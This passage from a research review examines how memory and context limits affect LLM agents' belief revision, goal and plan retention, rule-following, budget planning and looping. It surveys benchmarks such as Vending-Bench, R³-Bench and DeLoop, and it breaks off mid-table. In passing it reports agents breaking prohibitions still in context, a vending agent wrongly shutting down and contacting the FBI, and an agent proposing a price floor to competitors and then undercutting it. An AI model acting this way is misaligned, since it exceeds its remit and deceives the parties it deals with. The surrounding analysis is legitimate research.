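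After each result, the harness would copy the run, ask the copy how likely the server is to be at fault, and then discard the copy so that the question doesn't affect the original. The answers would show when the agent settled on an explanation and how much contrary evidence it needed to change its mind. A program can calculate the correct probability at each point, and comparing the answers with it would distinguish late revision from reasonable patience. For example, if the server leads by four equally strong results, an agent should keep blaming it until the database has caught up, but an agent that needs another twelve results is revising too late.

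Half of the agents should receive the evidence in reverse order. The full evidence supports the same conclusion in either order, so any difference between the two groups' final answers would show how much early or late results distorted their judgement.

If a memory limit causes late revision, the delay should grow as the memory budget shrinks, mainly after the first compaction. Adding a one-line tally of the evidence to each summary should remove most of the added delay. If agents with the full history revise just as late, they are failing to use evidence in their context, and a larger memory budget won't correct that.

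## Do agents lose their goals and plans during long runs?

Recent agents rarely lose their main goal, even in runs of about a thousand model calls. They sometimes depart from their first plan, usually for a good reason. They seem less reliable at following standing prohibitions, and some models break them while the rule is still in their context.

Theories of limited memory predict a difference of this kind. Suppose that keeping an instruction in memory carries a penalty of k per step, that the agent needs it on a fraction p of its steps, and that acting without it on those steps loses L. The instruction is worth keeping if

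p × L > k

A coding agent needs its current subtask at nearly every step. It needs its plan mainly when choosing the next subtask, and it might need a rule such as "never edit the production settings" at only one step in 500. If L were the same for all three, an agent short of memory should drop the rule first, then the plan, and the subtask last.

Editing the production settings may do thousands of times more harm than wasting a step, in which case a resource-rational agent would keep the rule. But a harness that drops the oldest text does so regardless of L. The goal is less likely to be lost, because the agent uses it constantly and harnesses usually protect the user's request.

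### How long a plan keeps its influence

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested how long a written plan affects a model's internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B carried out 80 household tasks in ALFWorld. Before its second action, the researchers asked it to list the physical actions it would take, and the list stayed in its context. They then replayed each run with the same actions and observations but without the request and the plan. Just before each action, they compared the model's activity in the two versions:

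contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

Here h_A and h_B are vectors that describe the activity with and without the plan exchange. The contrast is zero if they point in the same direction. It fell from an average of 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar fall. But with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it acts, the contrast grew to about 0.13 late in the run.

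As Mehta and Datta acknowledge, this doesn't show that Llama forgot the plan. A test of forgetting would show the plan to both versions and later remove it from one, but here one version never had it. That version's history also contained thoughts the model had written when it could see the plan. If the plan was to take an apple, heat it and put it on the table, a thought such as "I have the apple, so now I need to heat it" reveals much of the plan. The original plan may have less influence because its content is now elsewhere in the context. The two histories also differ in length, which can change the activity regardless of what the plan contains.

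In 31 runs where the agent strayed from its plan, the contrast fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the agent first strayed. This is weak evidence that a low contrast predicts straying, because the contrast may fall just as early in runs that follow the plan.

A separate experiment removed text from the agent's context during the run. It used 30 tasks, with 150 runs for each way of managing the context.

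| What the agent kept | Runs that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7 |
| Standing instructions and the last four messages | 22.0 |
| Standing instructions, the last four messages and the plan | 20.7 |
| Standing instructions, the last four messages and occasional plan reminders | 24.7 |

Compression did a lot of harm, but keeping the plan didn't help. The agent succeeded 31 times with the plan and 33 times without it. One likely reason is that an agent can write a new plan from the goal in a single step, but it can't work out which cupboards it has already searched. Losing track of progress may be the more serious problem. In AppWorld, for example, agents failed to recognise a finished task after a summary. The researchers didn't keep the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't estimate how much of the differences was due to chance.

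### Rules that require and rules that forbid

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) measured how well models follow rules as a conversation gets longer. Each model helped to debug a web application and, on the second turn, read a file containing eight rules. Three rules required something in every reply, such as the incident number INC-08453, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules. The longest contexts reached about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows, so the rules always remained in context.

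The table shows the percentage of reports that followed two of the rules, for the four models with results for each rule. Each figure comes from about 30 conversations.

| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Include incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | No bullet points | 60 | 27 | 10 |
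| Qwen 3.5 | Include incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 120B | No bullet points | 77 | 60 | 63 |
| Nemotron 120B | Include incident number | 37 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Include incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The paper's title is broader than these results. The clearest finding is that two models increasingly went back to using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 also got worse at avoiding code blocks, from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher in all four models. Qwen 3.5 ended its report with a required tag less than half the time at every length.

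The model may be copying its own earlier replies, which could explain much of the pattern. Each reply that includes the incident number adds another example for it to follow. A reply that avoids bullet points adds no comparable example, and using them even once gives the model a bad one. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect when they filled a model's history with its own wrong answers. Gamage thinks the main cause is that the model pays less attention to the rules as other text accumulates, but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

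The rule's age can't be the only cause of lower compliance. When Gamage added 20 tool descriptions to Qwen 3.5's context, about 10,000 tokens in total, compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 was 10% instead of 60%, although the rule was no older. It remains untested whether models would drift as quickly from a prohibition that would have serious consequences if broken, such as one against revealing a password.

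### Failures on longer tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose track of an instruction or a fact. In "catastrophic forgetting", the information is still in the context but the agent ignores it. In one example, an agent filters a shop's products to show only new ones but later puts a refurbished one in the basket. In "memory limitation", the harness has cut or summarised the information, or a search of external memory has missed it.

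The researchers lengthened tasks in four areas by adding subtasks and had a language model label the cause of each failure. Success fell steeply as the tasks grew. With simulated robot arms, GPT-5 mini succeeded 92.6% of the time on the shortest tasks and 7.4% on the longest. But forgetting during the run can't explain the drop on the robot-arm tasks, because GPT-5 mini wrote the entire sequence of movements before the robot began.

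Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they break failures down by area and model without showing how the mix changes with task length. Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, while memory limitation accounted for 18.3% and 2.2%, respectively. Catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 2.5% and 4.4%, so ignoring a visible instruction was rarely the main cause. The labels are somewhat uncertain because a model assigned them, and the researchers checked it against a person on only 40 failures.

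### When the vending machine stops selling

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes. Every model had runs that broke down. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its business had failed, declared it closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

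That agent did abandon its goal, but the trouble began with a misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived that morning when they were still on their way. When restocking failed, it tried to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of waiting. Backlund and Petersson found the same initial mistake in many other failed runs. The agent could have avoided the trouble without a better memory by checking the stock again later.

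The researchers also compared the average day when each model stopped selling with the average day when its context filled. Across nine models the correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits didn't cause the breakdowns. But that low correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its context would fill on day 111, and without it the correlation is about 0.81. Even the higher figure would be hard to interpret, because the speed at which a model works through the simulated days could by itself shift both dates.

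An agent can also keep a particular fact in view long after its context first fills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context filled on day 51 on average, but if it kept using tokens at the same rate, a fact from day 50 would stay in view until about day 101. Its sales stopped on day 102 on average, so the timing doesn't rule out a memory problem. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku provide better evidence against a memory explanation, because on average they stopped selling before their contexts filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory in a small test. These results and the delivery mistakes suggest that many breakdowns had other causes, but they don't show that memory never mattered.

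Newer versions make the task harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with complications such as adversarial suppliers, and *AutoVend* (2026) describes a related Arena in which several agents compete. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports on a competition in which Claude Opus 5 finished the year with an average balance of $11,182. An agent that gave up early would be unlikely to earn that much. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. This may have been a tactic, so departing from a stated plan doesn't by itself show that an agent has forgotten it.

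### A thousand calls on one game

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that current agents keep their goals. Agents built browser games from a written specification, starting with an empty folder. Builds averaged about a thousand model calls, and the harness compacted the context several times during a build.

The researchers divided the main agent's operations, such as editing a file or running a command, into four equal quarters and sampled up to eight from each. A language model then judged two things. Goal retention measures whether an operation still served the task, including any changes approved during the run. Plan adherence measures whether it followed the plan the agent wrote before it started coding. For both,

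rate = aligned operations / (aligned operations + deviating operations)

with unclear cases left out. The table gives the percentages for two models on the largest tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both measures throughout.

| Model | Measure | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Goal retention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Plan adherence | 100 | 100 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
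| Kimi K3 | Goal retention | 84.5 | 94.0 | 98.8 | 96.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Plan adherence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |

Nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's departures from the plan still served the goal. The agent typically departed from the plan because the approved scope had changed since it wrote the plan. Following the original plan more closely would have made some of that work worse.

Kimi K3's goal retention was lowest at the start, the opposite of what gradual forgetting would produce. Most of its deviations broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when it was supposed only to plan. Excluding these deviations, its goal retention over all full runs rises from 96.1% to 99.3%. But an agent can break a ban on coding during the planning stage only early in the run, so the timing is little evidence of whether prohibitions weaken later.

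The reviewers also sampled only about 8% of operations, so if an agent broke an important rule once, they would have about a 92% chance of missing it. The study included only finished builds, which may exclude some agents that completely lost their goals or plans. The reviewing models agreed on 92.3% of repeated goal judgements, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance because they labelled almost everything as aligned.

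### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the researchers measuring different things. An agent that put bullet points in every report would break Gamage's rule and still have perfect goal retention, as long as the reports helped with the task. The contrast in *Plans Fade Fast* tracks internal activity rather than rule-following or goal retention, and an agent can follow a plan whether the contrast is high or low. The results are compatible with agents that keep a goal they use constantly but sometimes neglect a rule they rarely need.

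Newer models may also be better at keeping their goals and plans. Vending-Bench's early failures involved models that are now very old, while Bai and colleagues used models from 2026. But age and size can't explain everything. Gamage tested all the models in spring 2026, and Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule, even though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters of Mistral Large 3. Differences in training seem a more likely explanation.

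The harness could matter just as much. The compressed agents in *Plans Fade Fast* kept only their instructions, four recent messages and, in some cases, the plan. The game-building agents had a written plan, a progress record outside the context and separate agents for individual subtasks. Nobody has run the same model in both kinds of harness, so the studies can't show how much the model and the harness each contributed.

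A direct comparison could include a rule that matters only once. For example, the instructions could prohibit deleting saved games, and after 800 calls the agent could encounter a bug that is easiest to fix by deleting one. Researchers could then check the saved context to see whether it still contained the rule when the agent chose a fix. If agents broke the rule only after a summary had left it out, compaction would be the likely cause.

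## Do agents adapt their planning to the budget they have?

Current agents seem to adapt their planning poorly to their budget unless they are trained to do so. A resource-rational planner, which makes the best use of limited resources, would change its strategy when given a smaller budget, whereas an agent that only performs worse hasn't adapted. For example, when debugging, a coding agent with a tight context budget should test one suspected cause at a time, while one with a generous budget can read widely first.

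### Six problems and one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models divide limited effort among problems. It has 50 contests in each of three subjects: olympiad maths, competitive programming and abstract reasoning puzzles. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without difficulty labels. In one setting, the model answers directly and the budget limits the tokens it can write. In the other, it works as an agent and the budget limits the actions it can use for computation, such as running a program. The researchers set each budget at 20% or 80% of what the same model used on average without a limit.

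These budgets limit effort rather than memory, since the model can stay within them without forgetting anything. The benchmark is still relevant because a planner that can't adapt its strategy to a visible budget is unlikely to adapt it to a less obvious memory limit.

A low score could simply mean that the problems are too hard. To check this, the researchers also gave each model every problem separately, five times at each of five spending levels. They then calculated the allocation that would have produced the most correct answers:

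maximise Σ qₚ(ℓₚ), subject to Σ b(ℓₚ) ≤ B

Here ℓₚ is the spending level for problem p, qₚ is the model's success rate on that problem at that level, b is the amount of budget the level uses, and B is the total contest budget. Suppose a model has 8 units for two problems. It solves the first 80% of the time with 2 units and 90% of the time with 8. It solves the second 60% of the time with 6 units but never with fewer. Spending 2 units on the first problem and 6 on the second gives an average of 1.4 correct answers, while spending all 8 on the first gives 0.9.

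The table shows correct answers out of six, averaged over the three subjects. In each pair, the model's own result comes first and the calculated best allocation second.

| Model | No tools, 20% budget | No tools, 80% budget | With tools, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.3 | 4.1 / 5.1 |
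| Hy-3 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 4.2 | 1.2 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 2.9 | 4.6 / 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 4.2 | 4.8 / 5.1 |

The best allocation beat the model's own in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and subject, and tied in the other. Without tools, it produced 1.16 more correct answers on average.

Some of this gap is probably noise. The calculation picks the level with the best observed success rate, and with only five attempts per level, that rate can easily be high by luck. If a model's true success rate on a problem were 50% at all five levels, the best of the five observed rates would average about 75%. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the best allocation as a diagnostic, not as a score the model could reliably reach.

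The paper also compares the models with a much simpler rule that splits the budget equally among the six problems. With the 80% budget and no tools, this rule did better than three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its detailed results. But the comparison favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 separate attempts was correct and used no more than a sixth of the contest budget. A problem that a model solves within that limit only 10% of the time would have about a 93% chance of counting as solved. The contest score, by contrast, is an average over runs.

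The order of the problems provides cleaner evidence because it was random, so it shouldn't affect how much effort a problem gets. Yet accuracy without tools was lower on the last problem than on the first for every model at both budgets. An equal share would be 16.7% of the output, but the first problem took between 16.9% and 23.5% with the 80% budget, depending on the model, and between 20.5% and 52.9% with the 20% budget. The tighter budget made the split more uneven for five of the six models. A good planner with a tight budget would instead look through the whole set for problems that need little output before starting on any of them.

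The longer prompt doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers showed two models all six problems but asked for only one answer, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

In one run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six programming problems. It spent all ten on one problem, writing, repairing and testing a solution that was still wrong at the end. In separate runs, it had solved four of the other five with two actions each. Each repair was a reasonable response to the latest error message, but the agent never considered whether another problem would be a better use of its remaining actions.

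### Do agents change course?

Ten people read all 18,000 contest runs and marked where a model changed its strategy. A change counted as resource-rational only if the model responded to new evidence and linked the change to a factor such as the problem's difficulty, the chance of success or the remaining budget. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro made such a change in more than half of its runs, although five of the six models did substantial work on more than half of the problems.

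The 50% line is only a reference point, since an agent with a good plan may have no reason to change it. Some models also had little chance to show a change, because Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the labels required an exact quotation from the run as evidence. GPT-5.5's looser budget for six abstract puzzles was 141 tokens, which leaves almost no room to discuss strategy. Only one person labelled each run, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree.

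To improve the agents' choices, the researchers then required agents with the 20% budget to take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. In programming, this rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct answers from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. In the other subjects, it helped in two cases and hurt in four.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work is worthwhile. A simpler reason may be that these three models had budgets of seven or eight actions in programming but only two or three in the other subjects, too few to try all six problems. Adaptation matters because a fixed rule that suits one budget can be impossible to follow under another.

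### Choosing what to learn

A memory limit should also affect how an agent explores. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions requires two or four ingredients in a particular order. After 12 practice trials, the player completes 144 trials, each time choosing a potion, trying a recipe and finding out whether it worked. The player must then give the recipes in a surprise test of 32 trials.

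Many people tried the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, pairing the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. Like searching corridors from left to right, working in a fixed order meant they didn't need to remember every failed pair.

The table gives the average percentage of correct recipes in the learning and test phases, and how often players tested recipes in this systematic way. Centaur is a language model trained on data from psychology experiments.

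| Player | Correct while learning | Correct in test | Systematic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 64 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 2.2 |
| Centaur | 26 | 17 | 3.4 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept repeating it, which explains its high score while learning and its low score in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything without much systematic testing. It didn't need a memory-saving trick because its context held the result of every earlier trial.

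In a more informative experiment, Molinaro and colleagues limited the context to 12, 24, 48 or 120 of the 188 trials, so the models no longer had the full record. Most models got fewer recipes right, but their choice of potions barely changed. Systematic testing, the strategy that people use to cope with forgetting, became if anything less common.

This is evidence against adaptation, but it isn't conclusive. The game's standard instructions don't mention that old trials might disappear, so a model would have had to infer this from the gaps in its record. The limit may also have been too loose. Four ingredients make only 12 ordered pairs, so a context of 12 trials can hold a complete search for a two-ingredient recipe if the model sticks to one potion. The measure also counts only one search order, so it would miss a model that was systematic in another way. Molinaro and colleagues call trimming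 the context a crude approximation of human memory. The models are also from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score during learning to 99%, but it then made almost no systematic tests.

### Showing an agent how much room is left

In the Minesweeper model of human planning, a planner that ignored its own forgetting took on more than its memory could hold. An agent may need information about its limit before it can plan around it. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBudget*, provide this information at each step. Before an agent reads a new search result, it sees the result's length and the space remaining:

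rₜ = B − |Cₜ|

B is the context budget and |Cₜ| is the length of the current context. The agent can leave its history alone, merge some blocks of it into a summary, or merge all of them. The shortened context C′ₜ must leave room for the new result oₜ:

|C′ₜ| ≤ B − |oₜ|

Suppose an agent has a budget of 8,000 tokens and its context already holds 6,500. It has 1,500 tokens left, so if the next result is 2,400 tokens long, it has to free at least 900 before it can read the result. Ordinary compaction would instead start when the context reached a fixed length.

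Wu and colleagues trained agents to make this choice by trial and error. An agent earned a reward for correct answers, but got nothing if its context ever exceeded the budget. The researchers tightened the budget from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens during training. The main test combined several unrelated questions into one long task. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-30B with an 8,000-token budget. Each answer scores up to 1 depending on how many words it shares with the correct answer, so the highest possible total is the number of questions.

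| Method | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0.94 | 2.08 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Summary when the context fills | 0.92 | 2.46 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Agent decides, untrained | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Agent decides, trained | 1.03 | 3.59 | 6.26 | 4.55 |

The untrained agent did worse when it controlled its own memory than when summarising was automatic. Training improved scores greatly, but even the trained agent scored less than 5 out of 32. It also scored lower with 32 questions than with 16.

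Telling an agent its remaining budget helped little if it had no way to compress its history. Removing the budget information from the trained method lowered its scores, but an agent that has learned to use this information may do badly without it even if it could have learned another way. The training schedule provides stronger evidence. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 32 questions with an 8,000-token budget, scored 1.32 when it had trained only at that budget and 2.94 when its budget had shrunk during training. Training with a shrinking budget seems to have taught it better habits, not just how to work within one particular limit. With only 4,000 tokens, it still scored 2.06, 1.7 times the best rival's score.

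### Letting the agent decide when to start afresh

ContextBudget trains an agent to fit its history into a stated limit. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead train the agent to judge what it needs to keep, without telling it how much space remains. They call this cognitive resource self-allocation. The agent has one tool for recording its plan, progress and confirmed facts, and another that clears everything except the instructions, the task and this record. It uses them whenever it judges that its context has become cluttered.

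On 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, an ordinary agent based on Qwen3-8B got 19.4% right. Adding the tools with only instructions raised this to 20.4%, and training raised it to 42.8%. Input fell from about 1,078,000 tokens per run to 136,000, because the trained agent made about a third as many model calls and each call was a little over a third as long on average.

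The trained agent cleared its context an average of 0.21 times per run, compared with 4.3 times for the untrained agent with the same tools, so the trained agent never cleared its context in at least 79% of its runs. Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent with good notes stops repeating searches and has less clutter to clear. Clearing the context rarely may be sensible planning, since clearing also discards details that the agent might need to correct a mistake.

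But clearing the context can't explain most of the gain. The training examples came from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, and they also demonstrated how to search and reason. CK-Pro-8B, another trained agent of the same size, scored 43.7% with a different method. In the cleanest comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 with no extra training got 30.7% of 150 hard web-search questions right with the two memory tools and 22.7% without them. The difference of 12 questions could be due to chance.

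Neither study settles whether agents adapt their planning to their budget. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so their results can't show whether the agent would plan differently under a smaller one. Wu and colleagues did vary it, but they mainly measured scores and how the agent compressed its history. An agent could learn to summarise at the right moment and still choose its searches as before. Researchers could test whether a tighter budget makes the agent finish one question before starting the next.

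### Are models just retrieving familiar answers?

Resource-rational models may be the wrong way to think about language models in the first place. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that people work out their decisions under limits on memory and calculation, whereas a language model can often retrieve a solution from its training text. For well-known strategic games, Teo writes this as

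human choice = standard solution + δ

model's choice = standard solution

where δ is the deviation that human limits produce. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Standard theory recommends accepting any positive offer, but people often refuse less than about 30% of the money. A model that has learned from textbooks could give the standard answer without calculating anything. If agents generally work this way, a planning model might fit an agent's moves and imply a memory limit that plays no part in how it chooses.

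Teo's second equation doesn't fit some of the paper's own evidence well. In a study Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the standard solution is never to cooperate. The model may have been retrieving something other than the standard solution, such as a social norm.

A more general reply, which Teo partly accepts, is that reasoning models do calculate, but only as far as their computation and context length allow. A new problem also forces a model to calculate, because its training text doesn't contain the solution. In such cases, Teo expects models to deviate from the standard solution in their own way. Their deviations should change with the amount of computation and jump when the context reaches its limit, but depend little on the opponent.

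A coding agent in an unfamiliar project is in much the same position, since it can't know from its training which experiments it has already run. The deletion test on CodeGym showed that an agent's choice depends on what is in its context, whether or not it reasons like a person.

The objection is more convincing about strategy. Most of a model's training text was written by people who didn't keep losing their notes, so the model's usual ways of searching may be suited to having a complete record. That could explain why shrinking the context in the potion game didn't produce systematic testing. It would also explain why training under a shrinking budget helps, since it gives the model examples of what works when memory is limited.

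### Working out a memory limit from behaviour

An observer can estimate how much an agent remembers from its actions alone, as the Minesweeper study did for people. The general method is to write down how a planner with memory m would behave, calculate how likely the observed actions are for each value of m, and compare the results:

P(m | actions) ∝ P(m) × Π P(aₜ | m, earlier actions)

Here P(m) is the probability of each memory size before seeing any actions, and the product multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices.

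Suppose the agent in the six-corridor example tries corridors A, B, C, D and then B again, all dead ends. An agent that remembered three or more failures would not have gone back to B. The probability of this exact sequence is 1/7,776 if the agent has no memory, 1/3,750 if it remembers one failure and 1/1,920 if it remembers two. If every memory size from zero to five was equally likely to begin with, the probabilities are now 14% for zero, 29% for one and 57% for two.

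Real agents sometimes repeat a call that is still in their context, so the model should allow for slips. If the agent ignores its memory 10% of the time and picks any corridor at random, a memory of three or more is still possible, with a probability of about 13%. More runs would narrow the estimate.

With an AI agent, the experimenter can test the method by having the harness keep the last two, four or eight failures in context. The estimates should change to match. If an agent with room for eight failures behaves as if it remembers two, it isn't using most of the information it has. The method might be especially useful with encrypted summaries, which researchers can't read.

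The main difficulty is distinguishing an agent's strategy from its memory. An agent that searches corridors from left to right may never repeat one, even if it remembers only the last, so the method would overestimate its memory. An agent that reruns a test because the test is unreliable would seem forgetful. The analysis therefore has to estimate search strategy and memory size together, preferably on tasks where the two predict different actions. Shuffling the corridor labels after every try would make a left-to-right search useless, while a unique picture in each corridor would keep the corridors recognisable. Comparing agents with and without the shuffling would then show whether a smaller budget makes them rely more on order, as a resource-rational planner should.

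## Which memory aids reduce these errors?

If an agent makes a mistake because it has lost information, restoring that information should fix it. If the mistake continues, the cause is probably how the agent uses the information it has. In the Minesweeper experiment, people who could still see earlier answers did better as the game went on, which suggests that lost information caused their mistakes. It explains only some of the mistakes agents make. Restoring lost information removes some of the loops that summaries cause, but agents also loop with the full history in view, and training can remove loops of that kind too.

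Chen and colleagues tried more than a dozen aids on CodeGym with Qwen3-8B. Retrieval memory keeps old history outside the context and brings back the parts that seem relevant. ACON tunes summary instructions using tasks that an agent solved with its full history but failed with a compressed one. LLMLingua-2 uses a small model to choose which words of the original text to keep. The duplicate blocker is the harness that refused to run repeated calls. Every row of the table except the full history has a 4,096-token limit.

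| Aid | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Ordinary summaries | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| Retrieval memory | 42.7 | 27.7 |
| ACON | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 46.7 | 23.7 |
| Duplicate blocker | 5.7 | 25.3 |
| Training on the agent's own loops | 6.1 | 25.9 |
| The same, plus loops from other environments | 10.1 | 30.3 |

The blocker's figure counts only calls that ran. With refused calls included, it is 46.7%.

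Summaries added 28.3 percentage points to the loop rate, and retrieval memory removed 14.6 of them, or about half. Missing information therefore seems to cause many of the added loops, and searching the old text can restore some of it. The success rates are harder to rank because most come from a single run of 300 tasks, which gives each a standard error of about 2.5 points. Retrieval memory may not help agents solve more tasks than ordinary summaries do.

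Three kinds of summary included an explicit log of past actions, yet agents that used them still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a structured log led to more loops than an ordinary summary (64.4% against 47.1%). Surprisingly, a one-line record of a call had prevented repeats almost as well as the original text in the deletion test. But in that test, the researchers supplied the line, and it covered the call that mattered. In a real run, the model writes the log and may omit a call or record it wrongly, and the relevant line is among many others.

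Fewer loops don't guarantee more solved tasks. Making the agent's choices more random raised the loop rate to 63.3% of runs, but success also rose, to 29.3%. Training only on loops from other environments left the loop rate at 55.3% and raised success to 31.3%.

Neither reminders nor self-criticism raised the success rate. When a program detected that the agent was stuck, the harness either reminded the model or had it criticise its own behaviour before acting. The success rate was 23.7% with reminders, 24.3% with self-criticism and 25.1% with neither. The loop rate is an unfair measure of reminders, because the agent has normally looped by the time one arrives. But runs were also barely shorter, at 14.9 steps with reminders and 15.0 without. A better test would use reminders that arrive before the agent repeats itself and include the earlier result.

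### Training on an agent's own loops

The training method, DeLoop, turns each loop into an example of what to avoid. For the agent that kept asking for the next unvisited server, the training pair has three parts:

- the history just before the repeated request
- the repeated request, as the action to avoid
- the agent's own later action, marking the server as visited, as the action to prefer

A program can find such pairs by comparing calls and results, so it doesn't need the task's correct answer. Of the 8,000 pairs, 82.6% came from failed runs.

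The training then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log π(y⁺) − change in log π(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred action, y⁻ is the repeat, and π is the probability the model gives to each. Each change is measured from the model before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.05. In one training run, the average log-probability of the preferred action fell by 7.1, from −44.0 to −51.1, and that of the repeat fell by 92.0, from −40.6 to −132.6. The expression inside σ is therefore 0.05 × (92.0 − 7.1), or about 4.2. Training made both actions less likely, but it reduced the probability of the repeat far more.

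At 250 points where the agent had looped, the trained agent ended the task much more often than the untrained one (24.0% of cases against 3.6%), but chose the recorded way out about as often (19.2% against 20.8%). Average run length fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7, which left few chances to loop. More forceful training produced an agent that looped in 0.7% of runs, but it took 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3% of them.

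Chen and colleagues express the trade-off as a limit. If every action after a summary has at least probability δ of being a repeat, and the agent makes at most ε repeats per task on average, then

average number of actions after the first summary ≤ ε/δ

With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.3, the agent can take only three actions on average. To loop less without giving up sooner, it has to get better at telling repeats from new actions. The trained agent improved at this. Among runs of 6 to 10 steps, the share with a loop fell from 33.2% to 13.1%. The share of repeated calls that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%, so the agent was still rechecking things that might have changed.

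After training, the two larger Qwen3 models recovered most of the success they had lost to compression, while Qwen3-8B solved about as many tasks as before. Training also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 46.3% to 51.3% in a test where nothing was missing from its context, so at least part of the benefit can't come from making up for lost information.

The benefit didn't extend to AppWorld. Training that included other environments cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate there from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 7.0% to 5.8%. Avoiding loops leaves an agent more turns, but they help little if it can rarely solve the task anyway.

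### Better instructions for writing summaries

Min and colleagues left the agent unchanged and improved the prompt for writing summaries. Their method, TRACE, extends their comparison of continuations from the same app state. It counts how many of the agent's next few actions cause an error or repeat an earlier call, and scores a summary s by the extra trouble it causes:

extra burden(s) = E[bad actions with s] − E[bad actions with the original text]

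Suppose an agent takes an average of 0.6 bad actions with the original text, 0.8 with summary A and 1.4 with summary B. Summary A adds 0.2 bad actions and summary B adds 0.8, so A is better. Subtracting the original-text average matters because a weak agent makes some errors whatever its context contains.

The researchers did this at 12 points, with three candidate summaries at each, and kept the best and worst. A language model then read these pairs, the agent's instructions and the existing summary prompt, and wrote five new prompts. It did not see the errors, which made it harder to write rules for individual failures. The researchers chose the prompt that helped the agent solve the most development tasks in each of two runs.

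The next table adds TRACE to the earlier results on 168 AppWorld tasks. OpenClaw's prompt was the best existing summary prompt for both models.

| Model | Context | Average success (%) | Solved in both runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
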